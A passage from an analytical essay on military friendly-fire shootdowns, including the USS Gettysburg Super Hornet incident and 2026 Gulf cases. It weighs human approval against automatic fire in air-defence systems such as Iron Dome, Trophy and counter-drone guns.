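The accounts of both 2026 cases are preliminary, and neither seems to have involved a ground-based weapon. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says the fighter may have been responding to Iranian drones. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) still called the fighter's role uncorroborated after Iranian television covered the story in June.

In that broadcast, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed that their low-level raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. CENTCOM had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft. But the men said their raid took place on the second day of the war, which would be 1 March, whereas the time CENTCOM gave corresponds to 07:03 on 2 March in Kuwait. They also had an obvious motive to take credit.

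If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a person made the same error three times in a row, as Scharre fears a faulty machine would. But unlike a Patriot crew, the pilot might have been able to recognise an F-15 by sight by flying closer, since it was daylight. An IFF reply or a warning from a controller who was following the American jets could also have prevented the shots. The public accounts do not show whether anyone sought an IFF reply or tried to warn the pilot.

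Even less is known about the "incorrect targeting" of the F-16 on 4 December. CENTCOM's preliminary statement does not identify the other American aircraft or its weapon (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16, while an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. It is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

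CENTCOM said the incident followed drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces, so the crew of the other aircraft may have been expecting an enemy. A link to civilian air traffic control would have done little to help identify a fighter. The relevant checks are IFF and a shared picture of where friendly aircraft are, and the investigation has not yet established whether these failed or nobody used them.

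### What the comparison group can show

Requiring a person to approve each shot does not prevent shootdowns like these. But these cases do not show that automatic fire would be safer, because they include only failures.

Suppose armed forces deal with 10,000 doubtful tracks. People decide whether to fire on 9,500 of them and wrongly shoot down one harmless aircraft per 1,000 tracks. Automatic systems handle the other 500 and make the same error once per 100. People would mistakenly shoot down nine or ten aircraft, and automatic systems would shoot down five. About two-thirds of the accidents would involve human approval, even though automatic fire was ten times as dangerous per track.

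A fair comparison would need to count how many harmless aircraft crews considered and spared, and how many real attackers they stopped, under similar conditions. Those figures are not public for any of these cases. The 160 flights over eastern Ukraine and the 30 at Tehran show that many airliners passed safely, but not how many of them a crew examined and chose not to fire on.

With the same equipment, automatic fire would probably have been worse than the crews' decisions near Tehran and in Ukraine. According to Bode and Watts, a Tor in automatic mode targets everything that its IFF does not identify as friendly. If the launcher near Tehran could not read civilian transponders, automatic mode would have endangered every airliner that came within range, whichever way the screen was turned. The lone Buk in Ukraine probably had much the same weakness.

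The case for automation is stronger when the computer has good data and people misreport it, as happened on Vincennes. In the shootdowns of MH17 and PS752, both the crews and their machines apparently lacked the information they needed, though air traffic controllers had it. Human approval adds most when the person has information that the weapon's sensors cannot supply, so a crew with no outside contact can add little.

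Bode and Watts argue that officials blame "human error" too readily and so avoid scrutiny of the technology. That is fair criticism of Iran's report on PS752, which never explained how the launcher came to be misaligned or why nobody noticed. But these gaps do not make the shootdown an accident of automation, because by Iran's own account a person fired despite having at least 20 seconds in which the rules told him to wait.

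Automation could also be used to prevent a launch. A launcher's software could block fire on a target that is climbing away from an airport unless a second person confirms the shot. This rule would delay the response to a real attack by seconds, and an attacker might learn to exploit it. It would often still be worth having near a working civilian airport, where almost every track is an airliner.

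## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook three F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis. The jets belonged to USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier that Gettysburg was defending in the Red Sea. Gettysburg shot down the first jet, whose two aviators ejected and survived. It narrowly missed the second and was close to firing at the third when someone on board yelled "abort". The crews that shot down MH17 and PS752 apparently had no contact with the people who could have corrected them, but Gettysburg's crew did, with a data link to the carrier's jets and a radar plane overhead.

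The navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025, with reports on three other accidents in the same strike group (a carrier, its aircraft and its escorts). According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), censors cut more from the Gettysburg report than from any of the others. The public record therefore has much more detail about faulty equipment and poor preparation than about what people said and did at their consoles in the last minutes.

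### From the strike to the shots

Truman's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, the carrier group's first strike of the deployment. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the Houthis hit back sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected, and that the carrier group spent several hours defending itself. In The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, a US official says the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Gettysburg's crew therefore had good reason to expect more missiles.

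Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to help defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) has the fullest public timeline, given in Greenwich time, three hours behind Yemen. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) is the source for the 92-second gap and the "abort".

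| Greenwich time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches its strike |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The Link 16 data link is down |
| Before 23:25 | The defending jets head home, and Gettysburg's crew comes to believe that all friendly aircraft have landed |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires an SM-2 missile at the first Super Hornet |
| 23:26 | It fires at the second, 92 seconds after the first shot |
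| Soon afterwards | It targets the third, and someone on board yells "abort" |
| Almost 23:30 | The officer on watch for the strike group has still not ordered a ceasefire |

Gettysburg's screens first showed the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and then the crew labelled them cruise missiles. Press accounts of the investigation do not report when each label changed.

The first jet was a tanker returning from refuelling other aircraft, about ten miles from the carrier. Its crew saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them. They ejected about three seconds before it hit, according to a source quoted in The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024).

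The crew of the second jet, a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. After its motor burned out, the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and exploded in the water.

It is unclear why the second missile missed. AP (2025) reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that it "deactivated". The aviators' description fits an abort, but it also fits a missile that failed to catch an accelerating jet. Such missiles normally burn out their motors and coast, so the burnout doesn't show which explanation is right. If the ship aborted the missile, the order took effect almost too late.

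### How the faults combined

A ship can recognise a returning friendly jet in several ways, and that night Gettysburg had trouble with most of them.

The first was IFF. The investigation, as quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the ship's equipment failed often and in different ways. The display sometimes kept showing old replies or left out the encrypted Mode 5 replies. At other times the computer did not match replies to the tracks from CEC, a network that merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft, so a jet could reply correctly and still appear on the shared picture as if it had not.

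Link 16 should have covered this gap, because each jet uses it to broadcast its own position and identity. But the link had dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shots, and the investigation lists a problem with these position reports among the cruiser's deficiencies.

Because a helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the engagements. Otherwise, the radar could have followed the jets continuously from their patrol to the carrier. A returning jet covers about six nautical miles a minute, so if the radar lost one for five minutes, it would reappear about 30 miles further on as a new track, and someone would have to identify it again. The E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's radar plane, might have filled the gap, but its radar was malfunctioning.

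An intermittent IFF fault can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown, because a crew that knows its IFF is dead will ignore a missing reply. Suppose ten tracks are approaching, eight of them friendly jets and two of them missiles. If the IFF misses one friendly reply in twenty, a track that doesn't reply has about a 17 per cent chance of being friendly. If a fault makes it miss half of them, the chance is 67 per cent. The track looks the same on the screen either way, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault will badly underestimate the risk of shooting down a friendly jet.

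Aegis also has an IFF safeguard, which Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. The system automatically challenges a target before any missile launch and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. But if the reply gets stuck in the computer, the safeguard does not receive it and permits the shot. According to Eyer, the ships were also under orders to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly, so the loss of replies that could have cleared the jets counted against them.

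The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with the article's own list of IFF and radar malfunctions, unless the claim is only that the missiles and launchers worked.

### What the radar could still show

A ship can measure an aircraft's speed and altitude without a reply from the aircraft. Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem* quotes a social media post in which the first jet's pilot said he had been at 17,000 feet and about 300 knots, descending to land. If 300 knots was the cockpit reading, his real speed would have been about 390 knots, because the instrument reads low in thin air.

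An anti-ship cruise missile normally flies low over the water, and the Houthis' probably fly at around 600 knots. A ballistic missile can come down from high altitude, but it moves much faster. A track three miles up and moving at 390 knots was therefore a poor match for either.

This does not prove that the crew ignored an obvious clue, because the ship's measurements are not public and the radar had only just regained full coverage. But according to The Washington Times, investigators also found "multiple data points" from which the operators should have recognised the aircraft as friendly.

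Eyer gives two possible examples in which the crew correctly identified the jet but then lost the identification. He says one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, but somebody mislabelled it as a missile when the radar found it again. He says another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer wrote before the navy finished its investigation and relied on unnamed sources. The investigation later confirmed his account of trouble with IFF and the Link 16 position reports, but press accounts of it do not mention either operator.

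### Who knew about the faults

Early in the deployment, the navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that connects Gettysburg to other ships and aircraft, according to Business Insider. Several of the cruiser's sailors knew from experience that its IFF was unreliable. But nobody reported the failures properly up the chain of command, and Air Force Times says the strike group left the IFF problems largely unaddressed.

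A new watch had just taken over in the combat information centre when the jets returned. The sailors at the consoles did not know that the IFF was failing and that a missing reply might therefore mean nothing. The outgoing watch had evidently not told them, though it could have done so in one sentence at the handover.

Other faults may have been unknown to everyone on board. Eyer says that NAVSEA delivered the ship's software with known defects and did not tell the crew. By his account, IFF replies, the jets' position reports and identifications based on radar signals tended to get stuck in the computer, and NAVSEA had known about the last of these problems since 2021. He also says that CEC was down that night and that the crew knew but failed to report it.

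Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk in a strike group with both unreliable equipment and inexperienced crews. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they were seeing.

Gettysburg was an unlikely ship to have these problems. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A* reported that it was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included its air defences. The investigation faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. That criticism is fair but needs qualifying. The sailors could not allow for a fault that nobody had told them about, though they could have asked for a second kind of evidence before treating a silent track as a missile.

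### Seven days out of 45

Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It returned to the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the strike. Before the deployment, the navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because it was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. One official told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

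The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence, but it took no part in planning the strike. The air-defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's plan for defending the ships, and some units never received the plan. Sailors in Gettysburg's combat information centre did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond.

The electronic faults made this ignorance matter more. The watch believed that every jet had already landed, so unknown tracks heading for the carrier looked like a new attack. If they had known that several Super Hornets were due back at about 23:25, they would have expected to see such tracks. A printed timetable and a count of the aircraft still in the air would not have depended on IFF, Link 16 or the Hawkeye.

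Tiredness may have contributed to the crew's failure to recognise the jets. Some sailors on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours, and according to the investigation, physical and psychological factors may have weakened their grasp of events. The investigation does not establish that a rested crew would have recognised the jets.

### Who gave the order

The investigation concluded that Hodges made the decision to fire, that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The War Zone prints "neither responsible nor prudent", but Breaking Defense, The Aviationist, The Washington Times and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) have "reasonable", which is probably the original wording.

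U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not name the Aegis setting in use, and neither do the press accounts. The evidence suggests that the missiles were fired with human approval. The investigators judged the decision to engage the aircraft and discussed how well the captain understood the situation when he made it. The ship had also targeted the third jet long enough for a shout to stop the launch, whereas in Auto-Special it would probably have fired within seconds.

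Neither point is conclusive. Enabling automatic fire is also a captain's decision, and investigators could have called that imprudent too. It is also not public whether Hodges approved each shot separately or who authorised the launches at the consoles. But a human-in-the-loop engagement is most likely. In that case, the machines did not provide the evidence or lost it, and a person decided to fire two shots based on the resulting label.

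Hodges handed over command in January 2025, at what the Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. Eyer also says that the navy did not fire him. Air Force Times says the navy "relieved" him, but the navy uses the same word for an ordinary change of command. Officials said that they had taken action against people involved but refused to name them or say what the action was.

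Eyer warned that the navy would blame one captain without addressing the wider problems. The published findings only partly match his warning. They put most of the blame on Hodges, but also describe failures by the strike group, the training system and the fleet commander.

How much blame Hodges deserved depends on what information counts as available to him. The investigators judged his decision against the "totality of information available" to him, but much of it may have been available only in the sense that somebody on the ship had it, as with the altitude read-outs on Vincennes. They also acknowledged that his team was unable to help him regain his grasp of the situation. Their better argument is that he could have understood beforehand that his equipment was faulty and his crew's skills were weak. He could then have required more evidence before firing, even without knowing that a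 particular track was a Super Hornet.

### Ninety-two seconds

The second shot is harder to excuse than the first, because people across the strike group had 92 seconds between the launches to prevent it, and some already knew that something was wrong. Phalanx operators may have five seconds to stop a mistake. If Gettysburg was about as far from the first jet as the carrier was, and its missile averaged 800 metres per second, the missile took around 23 seconds to reach the jet. This would have left more than a minute between the first hit and the second launch.

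The group's staff had their first sign of the mistake at 23:25, when their lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times does not give the exact time of this call, so it may have come after the second launch. According to Eyer, someone on the carrier had also announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not often or forcefully enough to get through. The investigation found that people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The carrier and the cruiser were also giving the aircrews conflicting information.

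The strike group's staff had the authority to stop Gettysburg from firing. The navy runs such groups by "command by negation", under which a subordinate such as the air-defence commander acts on his own judgement unless the admiral or his battle watch captain overrules him. The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The investigation also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

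Command by negation in effect put the admiral on the loop, able to veto a shot, while Hodges was probably in the loop, meaning that the ship needed his approval to fire. Neither arrangement protected the jets. The silence lasted nearly five minutes, so the speed of the computer cannot explain it.

More likely, each person assumed someone else had better information. The staff had put Gettysburg in charge of the air picture and would naturally hesitate to contradict it during an attack, much as Carlson on Sides had deferred to Vincennes. The cruiser's crew may even have taken the explosion as confirmation that they had destroyed a missile. These are inferences, because the published accounts do not explain why the battle watch captain waited.

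The investigators found a lack of what the navy calls "forceful backup", in which a junior who sees an error says so and keeps saying it until the senior responds. They found that sailors across the group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown. Bradley Martin, a retired navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that senior officers are obliged to override an order that could be wrong or dangerous. For the second shot, that would have meant stopping fire before working out who was right.

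Stopping was risky. If the second track had been a missile, a pause could have let it hit the carrier or the cruiser. But reports of a hit on a friendly jet made it much more likely that the second label was also wrong, because the same ship had applied the same label with the same equipment minutes or seconds earlier. Even someone who was not sure the first target had been friendly now had more reason to hold fire.

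### What held back the third shot

The third Super Hornet survived because someone aboard Gettysburg yelled "abort" before the ship fired at it. The public accounts do not identify this person or explain what he or she had noticed. By then the ship had already fired twice and the crew of the second jet had made several mayday calls, so there was more evidence of a mistake than 92 seconds earlier.

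An order shouted on the ship could also reach the people controlling the weapons directly, while the carrier's warnings competed with other traffic on a radio circuit and a listener had to work out which aircraft they concerned. "Abort" was an explicit instruction, whereas someone who heard that a jet was friendly still had to conclude that the engagement should stop.

One success does not show that a shout on board will usually prevent a shootdown. On Vincennes, an officer called out that the track might be an airliner, and the captain fired anyway. Luck has also prevented a shootdown. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, and Business Insider reports that the missiles failed to reach it only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

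### Repairs across the fleet

Engineers investigating Gettysburg's IFF problems found that the fault in how the system exchanged information with other systems affected more than cruisers. A navy officer told The War Zone that it was "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting around the Red Sea by December 2025, so other crews had probably relied on the same software. No other American ship is known to have shot down a friendly jet there, which may be partly due to better preparation and partly due to chance.

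The navy had by then spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, slightly less than the value of the lost jet, which Business Insider puts at roughly $60 million. The officer said engineers had worked to fix the IFF software but were still working through the remaining defects. The navy also started 15 training initiatives and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to include lessons from accidents in future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of units.

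Better software should make missing IFF replies rarer, which would have helped the watch on Gettysburg more than general advice to be careful. But rarer faults are easier to forget, and future crews will still need to know when their IFF is failing and have another way to keep track of their own returning aircraft. Censors removed many of the report's conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell whether ships must now pass on such faults at every change of watch.

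## Automatic defence against rockets and drones

The strongest case for supervised automatic fire comes from defences against rockets, shells and anti-tank missiles. These weapons leave little time for thought, and few harmless objects move as they do. Piloted aircraft do not fly like rockets, so a crew defending a town against rockets has an easier task than Gettysburg's crew, which had to tell returning jets from missiles on the same radar. Small drones can also arrive in large numbers, but they are much harder to tell apart from friendly aircraft.

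### Why a rocket is easier to identify

After its motor burns out, a short-range rocket coasts like a thrown stone. Gravity changes its vertical speed by about 9.8 metres per second every second, or almost 50 metres per second over five seconds of tracking. The vertical speed of a jet in level flight does not change, because its wings hold it up. A pilot could imitate the rocket only by letting the aircraft fall freely.

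The same path shows where the rocket will land. Without air resistance, a rocket that burns out near the ground at speed v and angle θ travels a distance of

range = v² × sin(2θ) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 300 metres per second and 45 degrees, the range is about 9.2 km and the flight lasts 43 seconds. A 1 per cent error in the measured speed moves the predicted impact by about 2 per cent, or some 180 metres. A computer can therefore safely ignore a rocket heading for the middle of a large empty area, but not one that will land just outside a town.

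Air defences generally identify threats by trajectory and speed, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). This works only if the software measures the path correctly, and in 2003 Patriot's computers apparently misclassified a jet as a ballistic missile.

### Iron Dome

Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011. A battery has a radar, a control unit and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 Tamir interceptors, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*.

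According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, the control unit predicts where each rocket will land and marks those that threaten a protected area. For each of these, it compares more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds, taking account of no-fire zones, falling debris and friendly aircraft. It then proposes one plan and prompts the operator for permission to launch. The operator can approve the plan, choose another or override the system.

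This is human-in-the-loop control, and soldiers describe it the same way. In The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, a lieutenant responsible for the Haifa area said that he approves each interceptor and sometimes has "only three to five seconds". An operator told Israel Today that a soldier always makes the final decision and presses the firing switch. SIPRI suggests that crews can also choose a human-on-the-loop mode, depending on the threat, but it does not document a shot fired that way.

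Iron Dome is therefore weaker evidence for automatic fire than people often assume. In three to five seconds, an officer can decide whether to fire but cannot recheck the computer's calculations. If officers nearly always accept the computer's plans, automatic fire would produce much the same results, but the army does not publish how often officers reject them.

Officers put Iron Dome's shoot-down rate at around 90 per cent. Ben Kimon reported a rate of 90.5 per cent in *Technical malfunction behind Iron Dome's below-average performance mid-week, army says*, for a week in which a fault had let some rockets through. The rate apparently covers only the rockets that crews tried to stop. Suppose an enemy fires 1,000 rockets, the computer ignores 600 as harmless, and interceptors destroy 360 of the other 400. The rate is 90 per cent, although 40 dangerous rockets get through. The rate also leaves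 out interceptors fired when there was no rocket.

### Firing at gunfire

On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome crews fired at machine-gun bullets that the system had misidentified as rockets heading towards the Israeli community of Zikim. The bullets came from a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reported that ten interceptors were fired, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reported about 20.

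Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said "we had five seconds to decide" and defended the battery commander's decision. He denied any human or technical error. The army had made the system more sensitive because it expected unrest along the border.

Bullets also follow a ballistic path, so a rocket-like path does not prove that an object is a rocket. The commander had to approve the shots but had little time to look for other evidence. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) describes a similar false launch after gunfire in 2015, following upgrades that had made the system more sensitive. The army blamed "incorrect identification" for another false launch, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border*.

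Nobody died in these launches, but false alarms can be dangerous. In 2018, sirens sent thousands of people running to shelters, and Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions. Gross suggests the army may have wrongly believed the exercise was aimed at Israel.

### Trophy, where approval is impossible

Israel's Trophy protects armoured vehicles against anti-tank rockets and missiles. Its sensors detect an incoming weapon and measure its speed and path, and the system then fires a countermeasure to destroy the weapon or set it off early. SIPRI examined 17 such systems and found that all were designed to do everything from detection to firing without a person, because there is no time for anyone to authorise or supervise a shot.

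SIPRI cites an estimate that a protection system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker fired from at least 400 metres away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 1.3 seconds. The crew can switch Trophy off or override it, but they have effectively no time to veto a single shot. When mounted on an unmanned vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator.

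The main danger from automatic defences on tanks is usually to people nearby. Many of these systems use explosives, so even a shot at a real threat can injure a civilian or a soldier walking beside the vehicle. The commander can reduce that risk by turning the system off in a crowd or keeping infantry at a distance. Identification is rarely the main problem, because few harmless objects fly straight at a tank at high speed.

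Israel reported far fewer vehicle losses in Gaza in 2014, when its tanks carried Trophy, than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars differed in other ways, so Trophy may not account for the entire drop. Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in 2014, but SIPRI found little public information about its effects on bystanders and gave no rate of false launches.

### Drones that look like friendly drones

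Iron Dome also shoots at drones, which do not follow a ballistic path. They can turn, fly slowly and stay low, and many reflect little radar energy. An Israeli surveillance drone can look much like one from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group.

Iron Dome shot down an Israeli Skylark drone during fighting in Gaza in May 2021. The army confirmed this, according to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021). The Jewish Press (2021) reported that the crew decided to fire and followed its procedures. The drone's unit had not coordinated the flight with the air force and did not answer an inquiry about it. In a later incident on the Lebanese border, soldiers fired two interceptors at another Israeli drone but did not damage it, according to Ynet's *Iron Dome triggered on Lebanon border after misidentification*.

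Calcalist's *Iron Dome's new nemesis* reports, citing senior officers, that Israel's defences had mistakenly shot down several Israeli Skylark drones by June 2024, after eight months of fighting with Hezbollah. Crews had also fired at flocks of migrating cranes. "When there is doubt, we launch Iron Dome interceptors," one officer said. More than 1,000 hostile drones and other flying objects had headed for Israel in that time. The army had not published the number of mistaken shots or friendly flights, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate.

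Firing when in doubt can be reasonable when the only likely mistake is destroying a small friendly drone such as a Skylark. If letting an attacking drone through would be 20 times as bad as losing the Skylark, firing has the lower expected loss once the chance of an attack exceeds about 5 per cent. But Israeli helicopters and fighters also hunt drones in the same airspace. If the track might be a helicopter, and shooting it down would be ten times as bad as missing an attacker, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent.

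As of May 2026, defence officials planned to deploy small radars widely to warn troops of drones and distinguish them from birds. The radars had so far been fairly unreliable and had produced "quite a few false alarms", according to Israel Hayom's *IDF seeks solutions amid fears of Hezbollah drone swarms* (2026).

### When an interceptor changes target

Even a correct decision to fire can endanger a friendly aircraft. In May 2021, an Iron Dome interceptor nearly hit an Israeli F-15. The ground crew noticed seconds before it would have hit and ordered the missile to self-destruct, according to Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021). Fragments still damaged the fuselage, but the pilots landed safely.

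Channel 12, quoted by Israel National News, reported that the crew had aimed at a rocket and that the interceptor then switched to the jet. If so, human approval before launch could not have prevented the error, because the crew had a real rocket to shoot at. The crew saved the plane by continuing to watch after launch.

In August 2024, fragments from another interceptor killed an Israeli sailor and wounded two others on a patrol boat as Hezbollah drones flew overhead. Fabian (2024), in *Israeli Navy sailor killed, two hurt by interceptor missile amid Hezbollah attack*, reported that investigators thought the interceptor had probably switched targets from a drone to the boat, and considered it less likely that it had hit a drone just above the boat. The air force said it had never encountered such a switch. That claim is hard to reconcile with Channel 12's account of the F-15.

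The Tamir has a relatively small warhead, which limits the damage from a mistake. But its nose, guidance section and spent motor usually fall to the ground fairly intact, according to the munitions database OSMP (2024), so an interceptor that destroys itself over a town can still hurt someone.

Israel left its airspace open to civil aviation during the 2021 fighting because it assumed Iron Dome could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, according to The EurAsian Times' *IAF’ F-15 Fighter Jet Almost Shot-Down By Israeli Iron Dome*. That ability gives airliners little protection from an interceptor that changes target in flight. Near a working airport, crews also need to keep interceptors away from the flight paths, so Iron Dome's display marks protected airspace.

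### The frigate Hessen

The German frigate Hessen fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in the Red Sea in late February 2024, and both missed. Sources date the incident from 24 to 27 February. Navy Times' *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024) cites an American official for the 27 February date.

The drone's IFF transponder was off. According to a briefing to the German parliament, quoted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire* (2024), the crew called the drone to try to identify it, informed allied ships and aircraft, and then fired under its rules of engagement. The missiles missed because of a fault in one of the ship's radar systems. The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* adds that inquiries to American forces had not clarified what the drone was. The drone was reportedly on a separate counter-terrorism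 mission, which may be why the forces protecting ships could not identify it.

In these accounts, the crew decided to fire, so the incident is not an example of automatic fire. Lack of time does not explain it well either. According to marineforum, the drone was flying at less than 500 km/h and passing the ship rather than heading for it. At 500 km/h, an aircraft takes almost two and a half minutes to cover 20 km. An automatic rule limited to objects on course to hit the ship would probably have excluded the Reaper, although a surveillance drone that flies past can still help an enemy aim.

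### Octopus

Ukraine and Britain produce Octopus, a small drone that intercepts Russia's Geran attack drones, which are copies of the Iranian Shahed. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* claims that Octopus can detect and destroy drones without a person approving each interception. Government descriptions do not confirm this. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *British government representatives were briefed on the latest version of the Octopus* mentions an "AI-based control system" but does not claim that the system selects targets by itself.

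RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, by the land-warfare researcher Jack Watling, reports that the Octopus interceptor uses image recognition to steer itself in the last phase of its flight. A person may still have chosen the target and launched the interceptor, as with many homing missiles. The word "autonomous" can easily mislead. The maker of Skyhammer, a British interceptor, calls its guidance system autonomous, but Janes reports that the guidance starts from a track supplied by a separate command system.

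A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second takes more than three minutes to cover 10 km, so a crew often has time to approve a single interception. Large numbers of drones are the main difficulty. RUSI describes an attack by 75 Geran drones on a Patriot battery in which the defenders shot down 73, or 97 per cent, but the Patriot was still damaged. If 75 drones arrived over ten minutes, one officer would have an average of eight seconds to decide on each.

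The Cipher Brief may therefore be right that requiring human approval would lead to deaths in such an attack, even if it overstates what Octopus does. Britain's defence ministry called the interceptors "highly effective", according to Breaking Defense's *UK commits to mass production of Ukrainian-made interceptor drones* (2025), but that doesn't show how many missed or chased the wrong drone. Interception is also getting harder because Gerans have returned to low altitude, where background clutter makes guidance more difficult, and Russia is testing faster jet-powered versions.

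### Bullfrog

In July 2026, the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a robotic gun mount, for a two-vehicle air-defence system called L-MADIS. Bullfrog's cameras and software find a drone, track it and aim a machine gun at it. The prototype contract is worth $6.2 million, according to TechSpot.

Sources disagree about whether a human must fire the Bullfrog gun. TechSpot reports that the maker, Allen Control Systems, requires an operator to give the firing command, and Mathews (2025) wrote that the software aims so that a human can shoot. But Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls the gun fully autonomous with a human on the loop. After a 2024 test, the company advertised that Bullfrog could autonomously do everything from detecting a drone to defeating it, according to Defense and Munitions' *Allen Control Systems successfully demonstrates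 Bullfrog counter-drone robotic gun system*.

The most likely explanation is that the weapon has two settings. The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* lists an autonomous mode and a semi-autonomous one that needs human authorisation. If that is correct, it matters which mode the Marines will use and when, but the published accounts of the contract do not make this clear.

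An operator has time to approve fire against a single drone. The Bullfrog gun can reportedly detect a drone at up to 1,500 metres and hit it at up to 800. A drone flying at 200 km/h takes nearly 13 seconds to cover the distance between those points, so an operator could decide before it came within range. The drone would reach the gun about 14 seconds after that. If seven drones attacked together, the operator would have less than four seconds for each, even using all 27 seconds between detection and arrival.

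In an army exercise in 2025, Bullfrog hit all seven drones that came within range, according to Defense and Munitions. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 59 to 100 per cent. The result does not show how often the software would aim at a bird or a friendly drone. More than 40 soldiers qualified on the system in under 30 minutes, but that does not mean they could recognise a false target.

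### When the record supports automatic fire

| | Rockets and shells | Anti-tank missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the path identify the threat? | Usually, but gunfire can look similar | Usually | Often not |
| Is there time to approve each shot? | Sometimes only seconds | No | Usually, unless many arrive together |
| Who or what may suffer from a mistake? | Aircraft nearby and people under debris | People beside the vehicle | Friendly drones and crewed aircraft |

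The case for automatic fire is strongest for Trophy, because requiring human approval would make the system useless and very few harmless objects resemble its targets. The case is also strong against a heavy rocket attack, if the area is free of friendly aircraft and the crew can destroy an interceptor in flight. The evidence from Iron Dome is indirect, since its crews apparently approve its shots.

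The record supports automatic fire against drones only where more drones arrive than people could handle, and where commanders can keep friendly aircraft out of the area or track them reliably. Somebody must also be able to switch the weapon off when these conditions end. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that users usually restrict such weapons to specific targets and uncluttered surroundings.

### From rockets to people

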